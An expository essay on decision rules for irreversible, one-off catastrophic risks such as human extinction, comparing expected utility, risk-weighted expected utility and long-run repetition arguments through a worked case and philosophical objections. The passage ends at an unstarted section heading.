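# Decision rules for catastrophic risks that cannot be repeated

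## What a non-repeatable loss is

A non-repeatable loss leaves the decision maker unable to take another risk, so no later gain can make up for it. Examples include a gambler staking and losing his whole fortune, and a species dying out. Human extinction has drawn the most attention, first because of nuclear weapons and more recently because of engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Most advice about risk assumes that the decision maker can carry on after a loss, like an insurer with thousands of other policies or an investor with another trading day. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians have proposed conflicting rules for cases in which the decision maker cannot.

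### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, which are the things the decision maker can do, states, which are facts outside her control that affect how the act turns out, and outcomes, which are what she ends up with. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10, where a utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes o, each multiplied by its probability given the act:

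EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now suppose the utilities were 4 for taking it, 2 for leaving it when it rains and 8 for leaving it when it doesn't. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

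Expected value is the same sum taken over the outcomes' values themselves, whether dollars, lives or years of consumption. The two sums can favor different choices because an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so anyone who goes by expected value should buy it for 9,000. Bernoulli thought that a rich man should buy it at that price but a pauper should not. Philosophers defend expected utility both by its long-run results and by axioms about rational preference, but the formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may be someone's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

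### Four properties that people run together

Writers describe extinction risks as one-off, irreversible, global and unprecedented. These are four separate properties, though writers often use the words interchangeably, and each causes a different difficulty. If the decision maker chooses only once, good and bad luck cannot even out over a series of similar bets. If the loss is irreversible, later success cannot repair it. If it strikes everyone at once, nobody is left unaffected to compensate the victims. If it is unprecedented, there are no past frequencies from which to estimate its probability.

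| | Does the choice come only once? | Is the loss irreversible? | Does it strike everyone at once? | What record of frequencies exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | No | Mostly not | No | Plentiful |
| Rare surgery | Yes, for the patient | Yes, if the patient dies | No | A few cases |
| Large asteroid strike | No, the exposure continues | Yes, if it causes extinction | Yes | Craters and sky surveys |
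| Loss of control over AI | Unclear | In the worst cases | In the worst cases | None |

Insurers can cover house fires because the fires happen separately. Suppose 10,000 owners each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their house in a given year. The insurer expects ten fires a year, and in about 96 years out of 100 it will pay for between four and sixteen. A premium slightly above a thousandth of the price of a house covers this. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 10,000 houses burn on the same night. The expected loss is still ten houses a year, but the fires are now correlated. The insurer pays nothing in almost every year, then owes the price of 10,000 houses at once and cannot pay it.

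AI already poses this problem on a scale well short of extinction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the insurance industry's usual tests to the failure of a single AI model on which many firms depend. The timing of such a failure is random enough, and its probability can be partly assessed because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and post-mortems. But the losses are not independent. Every insured party that uses the model would have a claim at the same moment, and a premium high enough to cover the combined loss would be more than anyone would pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is hopeful about insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), with one major exception for catastrophic risk from the most advanced agents, because of the size and correlation of the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls risks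 to human existence "obviously (commercially) uninsurable". Its author has argued elsewhere that a government could still charge risk-priced premiums for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. For extinction, such a premium could never pay a claim and could only make it more expensive to take the risk.

A loss is non-repeatable *for* somebody, as surgery shows. A patient who faces a rare operation chooses once and cannot recover from a fatal result. For the hospital, the same operation is one among thousands, and a life insurer can offset her death against the survival of other policyholders. Humanity as a whole belongs to no larger group that could offset its loss in this way. Data on rare operations is limited too, but a surgeon with eleven earlier cases and one death can at least calculate a rough death rate.

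A large asteroid strike would affect everyone and could be irreversible, but astronomers can reasonably estimate its probability from craters and counts of nearby objects. The risk is also not a single gamble, because the planet faces it every year.

Loss of control over AI is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the cases where regaining control is impossible are strictly irreversible. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others consider the whole scenario implausible. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy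 them. It is also debatable whether the choice comes only once. The move to very capable AI can be seen as a single step or as a long series of releases that each carry a small risk, and these two views require different calculations.

### Risk and uncertainty

Economists usually call the fourth property Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In 1921 he reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, as with fires or dice, and used "uncertainty" for those they cannot.

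Daniel Ellsberg later devised an urn that shows how differently people treat the two. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a chance below one third and the second implies the same of yellow, but the two chances must add up to two thirds. People who choose this way are avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

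*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These figures are degrees of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Someone who interprets probability as degree of belief can use them directly to calculate expected utility, but someone who sides with Knight would object that the calculation looks much more exact than the knowledge behind it.

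### One exposure and many

Ruin is a state that can never be left. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) describe it as an absorbing barrier, a point where a process stops permanently, however promising its future was. They contrast it with harm, which may be severe but leaves something to rebuild with. A gambler who loses half his money, for example, has suffered harm but can still earn more.

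If each period carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving T periods is (1 − p)^T. At a risk of 1% per decade, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The chance of survival falls to 50% after about 690 years and to 36.6% after a thousand.

When the danger changes over time, it is easier to work with the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard H. The probability of surviving the period is e^(−H), the limit of the product of the survival chances in each time slice as the slices shrink. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H). This is close to H when H is small, so an H of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%. But an H of 1 gives 63%, not 100%, because part of the hazard falls in futures where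 the catastrophe has already happened and cannot happen again.

Taleb and colleagues argue that a person who takes a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin, survives it and then takes another will eventually go bust with probability 1. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The first claim holds if the exposures continue forever and do not shrink too fast. The second also depends on that condition, which can fail. Suppose the cumulative hazard is 0.01 in the first decade and halves in every decade after that. The total never exceeds 0.02, so the chance of ever meeting ruin stays below 2%. Similarly, if people face a 1% risk of ruin once and never again, their total risk is 1%.

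Their argument applies more strongly to policies than to single acts. The reasoning that justifies one small gamble will usually justify the next, and someone who judges each gamble alone never considers the total risk. Twenty releases of AI models, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, would carry a combined chance of 9.5%.

### The value of a statistical life

Comparing a risk of death with the cost of reducing it requires a common unit. Economists use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people or agencies trade money against small changes in the risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer death on average, so the value of a statistical life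 is $10 million. This figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

US agencies use different values for a statistical life. EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) recommend $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates that range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Most of the estimates are based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and all date from between 1974 and 1991. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. According to Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, EPA will stop calculating the economic benefits to health when it sets limits on air pollution.

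A figure drawn from dangerous jobs may not carry over to the death of everyone. The size of the risk is not a major problem, because EPA has in mind reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and cutting a risk by half a percentage point over a decade comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year. The kind of risk is a bigger problem. EPA warns that applying values for ordinary risks to catastrophic ones may introduce bias, and finds too little evidence to say how large a correction should be. The method itself also gives reason for doubt, because it adds up what individuals would pay for their own safety. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die gives each person the same risk as the certain death of eighty million people picked at random, so the method has to put the same price on both, even though humanity is certain to survive the second.

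### The worked case

The following sections apply each rule to one small case, with values measured in years of present consumption. Surviving the coming decade is worth 120, which is Jones's estimate of what the rest of an average American's life will be worth at that point, and catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 1%. A programme that costs 2% of income a year for ten years, or 0.2 in total, lowers the chance to 0.5%. Any catastrophe comes at the end of the decade, after people have paid for the programme, so the 0.2 is spent whether or not catastrophe occurs.

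| | Value if no catastrophe | Value if catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 120 | 0 | 1% | 118.8 |
| With the programme | 119.8 | −0.2 | 0.5% | 119.2 |

The expected value is 0.99 × 120 = 118.8 without the programme and 0.995 × 120 − 0.2 = 119.2 with it. The programme is therefore better by 0.4 units, or nearly five months of consumption. This margin is fairly comfortable, because the extra half percentage point of safety is worth 0.6 units, three times what the programme costs. The programme would still break even if survival were worth only 40 units.

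The case has three of the four properties: the decision makers choose once, the loss is irreversible, and it includes everyone. It lacks the fourth because the 1% and 0.5% figures are stipulated, whereas in real life people would have to argue about them.

It also shows why relying on an average is odd here, since nobody ever receives 119.2. With probability 99.5%, the programme makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, because none was coming or because it comes anyway, and people are 0.2 poorer. The whole argument for paying rests on the remaining 0.5%, and there will be no second decade of the same kind to provide another chance at that benefit.

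## Expected utility and risk aversion in a single choice

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a defense of expected utility that does not depend on luck evening out over many choices. They set out conditions that a person's preferences should meet at a single moment, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if to maximize expected utility. If rationality requires meeting those conditions, they apply to a choice about extinction as much as to an ordinary bet.

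### The axioms and the theorem

The conditions, or axioms, concern lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. They appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) in roughly this form:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
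- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a chance p of B, with C otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is.

The usual defense of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A ends up with A again and one dollar less.

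Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

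The expected utility theorem derives utilities from a person's preferences, so it does not determine how bad extinction is. Its axioms rule out only inconsistent preferences. Two people could satisfy every axiom even if one would accept a 1 in 600 chance of extinction in return for a modest gain and the other would accept no more than a 1 in a billion chance.

The argument from the theorem to a rule for rational choice needs two further premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from the mathematics. The first is that rationality requires people to follow the axioms. The second is that someone whose choices fit the expected utility formula actually has the beliefs and desires in the formula, even though other formulas would fit the same choices. The second premise matters less to a person who only wants to know what to choose, and most of the dispute about catastrophe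 concerns the first.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, which nobody can do for an unprecedented catastrophe. The statistician Leonard Savage removed this limitation in 1954 by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His method requires people to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Luce and Suppes objected that these assignments include an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

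### Is any chance of extinction small enough?

Let A be extinction, B life as it is, and C life with a modest improvement. If C is better than B, continuity implies that a rational person would accept some nonzero chance of extinction to get C. In the worked case, where survival is worth 120 years of consumption, a gain of 2% of income for ten years is worth 0.2 years. Someone who goes by expected value would accept a chance of extinction of up to 0.2/120, or 1 in 600, in return.

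People trade small risks of their own death for small gains, even though many feel that no chance of death would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance that a car will kill them. It doesn't follow that they should trade small risks of everyone's death for small gains, but those who refuse need another decision rule, and the two obvious candidates both work badly.

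One way to reject continuity is to give extinction an infinitely negative utility, but this makes the worked case impossible to decide. A 1% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so halving the risk does not change the expected utility. The other way is to rank options by their chance of extinction first and use everything else only to break ties. That rule favors the programme, but it would also favor giving up nearly all income to lower the risk by one in a trillion. Almost any large undertaking changes the chance of extinction slightly, so income, health and freedom would hardly ever affect a decision. Continuity therefore seems easier to accept than to reject, although it does not settle how small the acceptable chance is.

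Independence faces a better-known challenge. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of lotteries much like these, each with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First pair, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second pair, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second pair, alternative | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

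Many people take the safe option in the first pair and the gamble in the second, which violates the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under either option, so only tickets 1 to 34 should affect the choice. Each option's payoffs on those tickets are the same in both pairs, so anyone who gambles in one pair should gamble in the other.

The same choices can represent extinction risks if $0 stands for extinction, $2,400 for survival at today's living standards and $2,500 for survival at slightly higher ones. In the second pair, tickets 35 to 100 stand for an asteroid that nobody can stop. A person with Allais's preferences would refuse to risk extinction for a little more wealth when humanity is otherwise safe, but would accept the risk when humanity is probably doomed anyway. That looks like a mistake, because the gamble matters only if the asteroid misses,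 and in that case people have just as much to lose as in the first pair. People may avoid the first gamble because they would bitterly regret ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, but this common defence of Allais's preferences doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to regret it.

### What a concave utility function can express

The standard way to represent caution in expected utility theory is with a concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly as wealth or consumption grows. A loss therefore lowers utility more than a gain of the same size raises it. Economists often use the form u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1, the function is the logarithm. An even chance of doubling or halving one's consumption is as good as a certain 125% of present consumption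 when γ = 0, 100% when γ = 1, and 80% when γ = 2.

This kind of caution matters little when the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction. If two programmes cost the same, every utility function that ranks survival higher favors the programme with the better chance of survival. The function's curvature makes no difference, because a curve needs at least three points and there are only two. The formula also gives no sensible utility for extinction. If c falls to zero, utility falls to minus infinity whenever γ is 1 or more, which brings back the problem of infinite losses. Economists therefore have to set the utility of not existing separately.

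In the worked case, the curvature of the utility function can affect only how the programme's cost compares with survival. Suppose the utility function applies to yearly consumption and survival stays at 120 units, each worth a year of consumption at today's margin. The largest share of income worth paying is then 6% with γ = 0, 5.8% with γ = 1 and 5.7% with γ = 2. Greater risk aversion slightly lowers the amount because each further cut in consumption loses more utility than the last. Someone could instead apply a concave function to the total value of the future, so that the last 0.2 of 120 units matters less than an average 0.2. A square-root function would make survival about twice as important relative to the cost. But this has the same effect as valuing survival at 240 units instead of 120, and it provides no reason for choosing 240.

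### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, building on work by the economist John Quiggin, represents caution in a different place. In her theory people can agree about how good every outcome is and how probable it is, and still reasonably differ about how much the worse outcomes should count. Her formula, as it appears in Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, ranks the possible utilities of an option from the lowest, u₁, to the highest, uₙ:

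REU = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(P(at least uⱼ)), summed from j = 2 to n

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, uncertain improvements count for less, and the person is risk-averse. Buchak suggests r(p) = p² as a reasonable attitude.

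Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted value is only 0.25 × 100 = 25. She therefore prefers the safe reserve, even though her enjoyment of each new species does not diminish.

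In the worked case, the rule gives 120 × 0.99² = 117.61 without the programme and 120 × 0.995² − 0.2 = 118.60 with it. The benefit before costs is about 1.19 units, compared with 0.6 under expected value, so the largest share of income worth paying for ten years rises from 6% to about 12%. The benefit roughly doubles because the slope of p² is close to 2 when survival is almost certain. Continuity still holds, so some risk remains acceptable. For a gain of 0.2 units, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 1,200.

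The slope of p² is much lower when survival is unlikely, so the same cut in risk is worth different amounts at different starting points:

| Chance of catastrophe | Largest share of income worth paying, expected value | Largest share worth paying, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.5% | 6% | 11.9% |
| From 50% to 49.5% | 6% | 6.0% |
| From 90% to 89.5% | 6% | 1.2% |

Someone who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense and thinks extinction very likely would pay less to reduce the risk than a risk-neutral person would. Survival is then an unlikely good outcome, and a person with this attitude gives such outcomes less weight. Risk aversion is therefore a poor guide to how much someone will spend to prevent extinction unless we also know how likely they think it is.

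### When survival might be worse than extinction

So far extinction has been the worst possible outcome. If a long future of misery would be worse, the same caution can count against survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, develops this into an argument with four premises:

1. Morality settles how good each outcome is, and the correct theory of rational choice settles how to act when the outcome is uncertain.
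2. The correct theory allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes, as Buchak's does.
3. A moral choice should reflect either the chooser's own attitude to risk or a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious.
4. With a moderately cautious attitude and plausible numbers, hastening extinction ranks above doing nothing, and doing nothing ranks above preventing extinction.

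It would follow that cautious people, and perhaps everyone, should prefer extinction sooner. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with the moral outlook behind the numbers, but he is agnostic.

He assigns a long happy future a utility of 10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a long miserable one a utility of −10¹⁹ and a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance and a utility near zero on this scale, and some middling future accounts for nearly all the rest. Under expected utility, the happy future contributes 10¹⁴ and the miserable one subtracts 10¹², so preventing extinction is clearly good. With r(p) = p², the weight on the happy future falls to 1 in 10 billion and its contribution to 10⁹. The weight on the miserable future doubles, so it now subtracts 2 × 10¹², which is 2,000 times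 what the happy future contributes.

Smaller numbers show the same reversal. Let extinction have a utility of 0, and suppose survival leads to one of three futures:

| Future if humanity survives | Utility | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| Middling | 1 | 85% | 89.25% |
| Terrible | −100 | 5% | 9.75% |

The expected utility of survival is 5.85, but its risk-weighted value is −7.86, which is worse than extinction. Adding a 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected utility to 5.79 and raises the risk-weighted value to −7.80.

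The fourth premise depends heavily on the very good future being improbable. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* simplifies the choice to painless extinction, a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones. If humanity survives, suppose the happy lives have a utility of 100 and a 70% chance, and the miserable lives have a utility of −100 and a 30% chance. The risk-weighted value of certain survival is then −2, so certain extinction is still better. But adding a 1% chance of extinction lowers the value to about −2.6, because most of that 1% is taken from the chance of a happy future. Someone could therefore rank certain extinction above certain survival and still have reason to reduce a small risk of extinction.

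The argument fails in the worked case for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of the futures in which people survive are as bad as the others are good, with a value of −120. Halving the risk of extinction is then worth 1.16 units instead of 1.19. A remote chance of misery does not overturn the case for survival when most futures in which people survive are good.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object to the practical conclusion even for very cautious people. Anyone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Under any attitude to risk, replacing a given chance of misery with the same chance of a decent future is better than replacing it with extinction. People also could not bring about extinction by the peaceful, voluntary means the argument imagines. The realistic routes include war, engineered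 disease and reckless development of AI, and these could leave survivors in the miserable future that the cautious person wants to avoid. This reply seems hard to answer as long as any direct work against misery is possible.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue against the third premise. Pettigrew defends it with the example of a mountaineer who must decide for a roped party whether to climb a dangerous stretch, and who ought to turn back if some of the others are cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this better. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

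The premise is even harder to apply to future people, because present choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a prospective parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, who will certainly have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up to be cautious and the second to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favors having had the other. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues more generally that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it is not.

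Buchak has used her theory to defend preventing extinction. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that people with a fixed sum to spend should prioritize averting extinction over improving the health of people alive today, but should prioritize present health over improving the chances of a wonderful distant future. She and Pettigrew disagree more about which outcomes rank worst than about the rule.

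### The sure-thing principle and free information

Savage's version of independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result in some event, what that result is should not affect the choice between them. Buchak's rule can accommodate Allais's preferences because it breaks this principle. For example, with r(p) = p^1.2 and utility proportional to money, it favors the safe option in the first pair and the gamble in the second.

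A variant of the worked case shows what the violation involves. A coin toss decides whether the coming decade is safe and worth 120 units (tails) or carries the usual 1% risk (heads). On heads, people can halve the risk by paying for a programme that costs 1 unit, or 10% of income for ten years. Someone with r(p) = p² who knows that the coin landed heads will pay, because the benefit of 1.19 units exceeds the price. But before the toss she prefers a plan never to pay, worth 118.80, to a plan to pay on heads, worth 118.65. Now suppose that tails means certain extinction by an asteroid instead of safety. Paying on heads becomes the better plan, at 29.45 against 29.40. Her decision about heads has changed because of what happens on tails, where she pays nothing and the programme has no effect.

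The reason is that safety on tails puts the cost in the worse half of her prospects, which has three quarters of the weight. A payment she makes with a probability of 50% therefore counts as if its probability were 75%. Buchak would say that this is what caring about risk means: a person has to choose one option for all the states she might be in, and she may care about the option's worst result as well as about each state separately. This answer is coherent, but it is less persuasive when one of the states is an asteroid strike that has nothing to do with the programme.

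The same person also has a reason to refuse free information. If she learns the result of the toss before deciding, she will pay on heads, and she now values that prospect at 118.65. If she doesn't learn it, she can go without the programme, which she values at 118.80. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility and updates her beliefs in the standard way never has a reason to turn down free evidence that bears on her choice.

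Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report Buchak's reply that free information may be misleading. Even true information can lead to a choice that turns out worse. On heads, this person would pay a tenth of her income for a decade, and in 99.5% of cases the payment would not change whether catastrophe happens. A cautious person may give extra weight to the possibility of paying without changing the outcome. Another response is resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. She could then look at the coin and still decline to pay, but this would go against her preference once she knew the result.

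Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a case that Buchak's reply does not cover. Every civilization has a 30% chance of dystopia and a 70% chance of utopia, and all civilizations turn out the same way. With r(p) = p², humanity judges this gamble not worth taking on any planet. It can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it also prevent civilization on a second planet. Waiting can only add an option, and it involves no misleading information. Yet if utopia is worth 100 and dystopia −100, ending itself now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5. This may be the most awkward result for public policy, because governments often delay irreversible steps to gain information and new options.

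### Fear of disaster and fear of making no difference

People who call themselves risk-averse about charity often mean mainly that they want to avoid having made no difference. Wilkinson compares a $50 donation that is certain to cure one person of blindness with a $50 donation to a lobbying campaign that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. The campaign cures slightly more people on average, but many donors would choose the certain cure because the other donation will almost certainly cure no one. Fear of a terrible world does not explain this choice well, because millions of people will be blind either way and a concave function of the total is almost straight over a range of 101 people.

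In the worked case, a person who fears a terrible world applies r(p) = p² to the value of the future and finds that the programme adds 0.99 units after its cost. A person who fears making no difference applies the same function to the change the programme causes, which is a gain of 119.8 units with a probability of 0.5% and a loss of 0.2 otherwise. The expected value of that change is still 0.4, but its risk-weighted value is −0.2 + 120 × 0.005² = −0.197, so this person would reject the programme. The largest share of income worth paying is about 12% for the first person and 0.03% for the second.

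Wanting to make a difference is a poor basis for a policy against catastrophe, though it is understandable in a donor. If a hundred governments could halve the risk by each paying a hundredth of the cost, each would see an even smaller chance that its own contribution mattered, and all might refuse to pay. The people at risk have no reason to care which government's payment saved them.

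## Whether repetition justifies expected value

The axioms in the last section leave people free to be cautious. An older defense of expected value would remove most of that freedom by appealing to repetition. Someone who faces thousands of risky choices can expect good and bad luck to even out, so turning down favorable gambles will only make her poorer in the long run. If this argument applies to catastrophes, a person who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² should pay at most 6% of income for the programme in the worked case, rather than 12%. That is the same limit as for someone who maximizes expected value.

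The argument has four premises:

1. People face a long series of risky choices.
2. Over a long series of independent gambles, the average result almost certainly comes close to the average expected value.
3. Almost everyone, cautious or not, therefore prefers the plan of always taking the option with the higher expected value.
4. People should make each choice as the best plan for the whole series requires.

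It would follow that people should go by expected value every time, even in a choice they will never face again.

The second premise rests on the law of large numbers. The expected total of n independent gambles of similar size grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, grows only in proportion to √n. The average result per gamble therefore varies less as n grows, even though the spread of the total keeps increasing.

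### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalled offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets. His answer sounds sensible, since the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, puts the chance of losing money on them at about 0.04%.

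Samuelson thought it was a mistake to refuse one bet but accept a hundred. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the series could bring him to, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. After ninety-nine bets he would refuse the hundredth, so a hundred bets are worse for him than ninety-nine. The same reasoning rules out the ninety-ninth bet, and so on back to the first. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and would always refuse one bet must therefore refuse every series of them.

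The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) shows that, under this assumption, once he is $2,000 richer, an extra dollar can be worth at most 0.2% of what it would be worth to him after a $100 loss. Few people value money like that. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the bet only if her total wealth were below $200. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher levels of wealth.

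He also made a point about insurance that matters more for catastrophe. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Each owner of the company becomes safer only when more owners share the risk on the same ships. The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which would have spread the original risk instead of adding ninety-nine new ones. Nobody can divide extinction into a hundred separate losses, each a hundredth as bad.

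### Planning for a whole life

Buchak's rule can explain why the colleague refuses one bet but accepts a hundred. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, one bet is worth −$25 to him, two are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9 and a hundred are worth about $4,155. Thoma bases an objection to the rule on this same effect of combining bets. People take small risks constantly, such as catching an unreliable train when they could cycle. Under Buchak's rule, the gambles a person expects to take later affect how much the present one is worth, so she ought to evaluate them all together. If she does, she should treat each small gamble almost as if she were not averse to risk. If she may instead group her gambles however she likes, the rule permits almost any choice and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Thoma draws this conclusion only for small stakes.

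In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao (2021) extends the argument to moral decisions. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease, and an official can either save 400 of them for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many people would save the 400. But if officials face a hundred such choices with independent results, always gambling saves 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for always taking the certain option, and it saves fewer people only 1.8% of the time. The argument also applies to choices that differ from one another, as long as their results are independent, no single choice has far higher stakes than the rest, and the person choosing is not extraordinarily averse to risk.

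Both versions rely on resolute choice, the principle that people should pick the best plan at the start and stick to it. Under sophisticated choice, the main rival principle, people should predict what they will want later and plan around that. Samuelson's colleague can predict that he will refuse the hundredth bet, since nothing comes after it, so he has no reason to take the ninety-ninth or any earlier bet. He gains nothing, although at the start he would have paid up to $4,155 to commit himself to the whole series. Zhao considers this irrational because a plan the colleague preferred was available and easy to follow.

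Stefánsson replies that nobody can choose today for the person she will be tomorrow. On this view, the hundred decisions are like a game among a hundred players, and the last player does better to refuse, whatever the others did. She is in the same position as a prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Anyone who thinks the colleague should be resolute has to explain why the prisoners should not be. The objection seems even stronger for governments, since one government really cannot choose for the next.

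However, the dispute matters less than it appears to. Thoma points out that the backward reasoning fails when people don't know which bet will be their last, and they rarely know this. Wilkinson adds that even sophisticated choosers come close to maximizing expected value in their early decisions, as long as their later choices will carry some risk whatever they do. In ordinary life, both conditions usually hold until near the end.

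### How long the long run has to be

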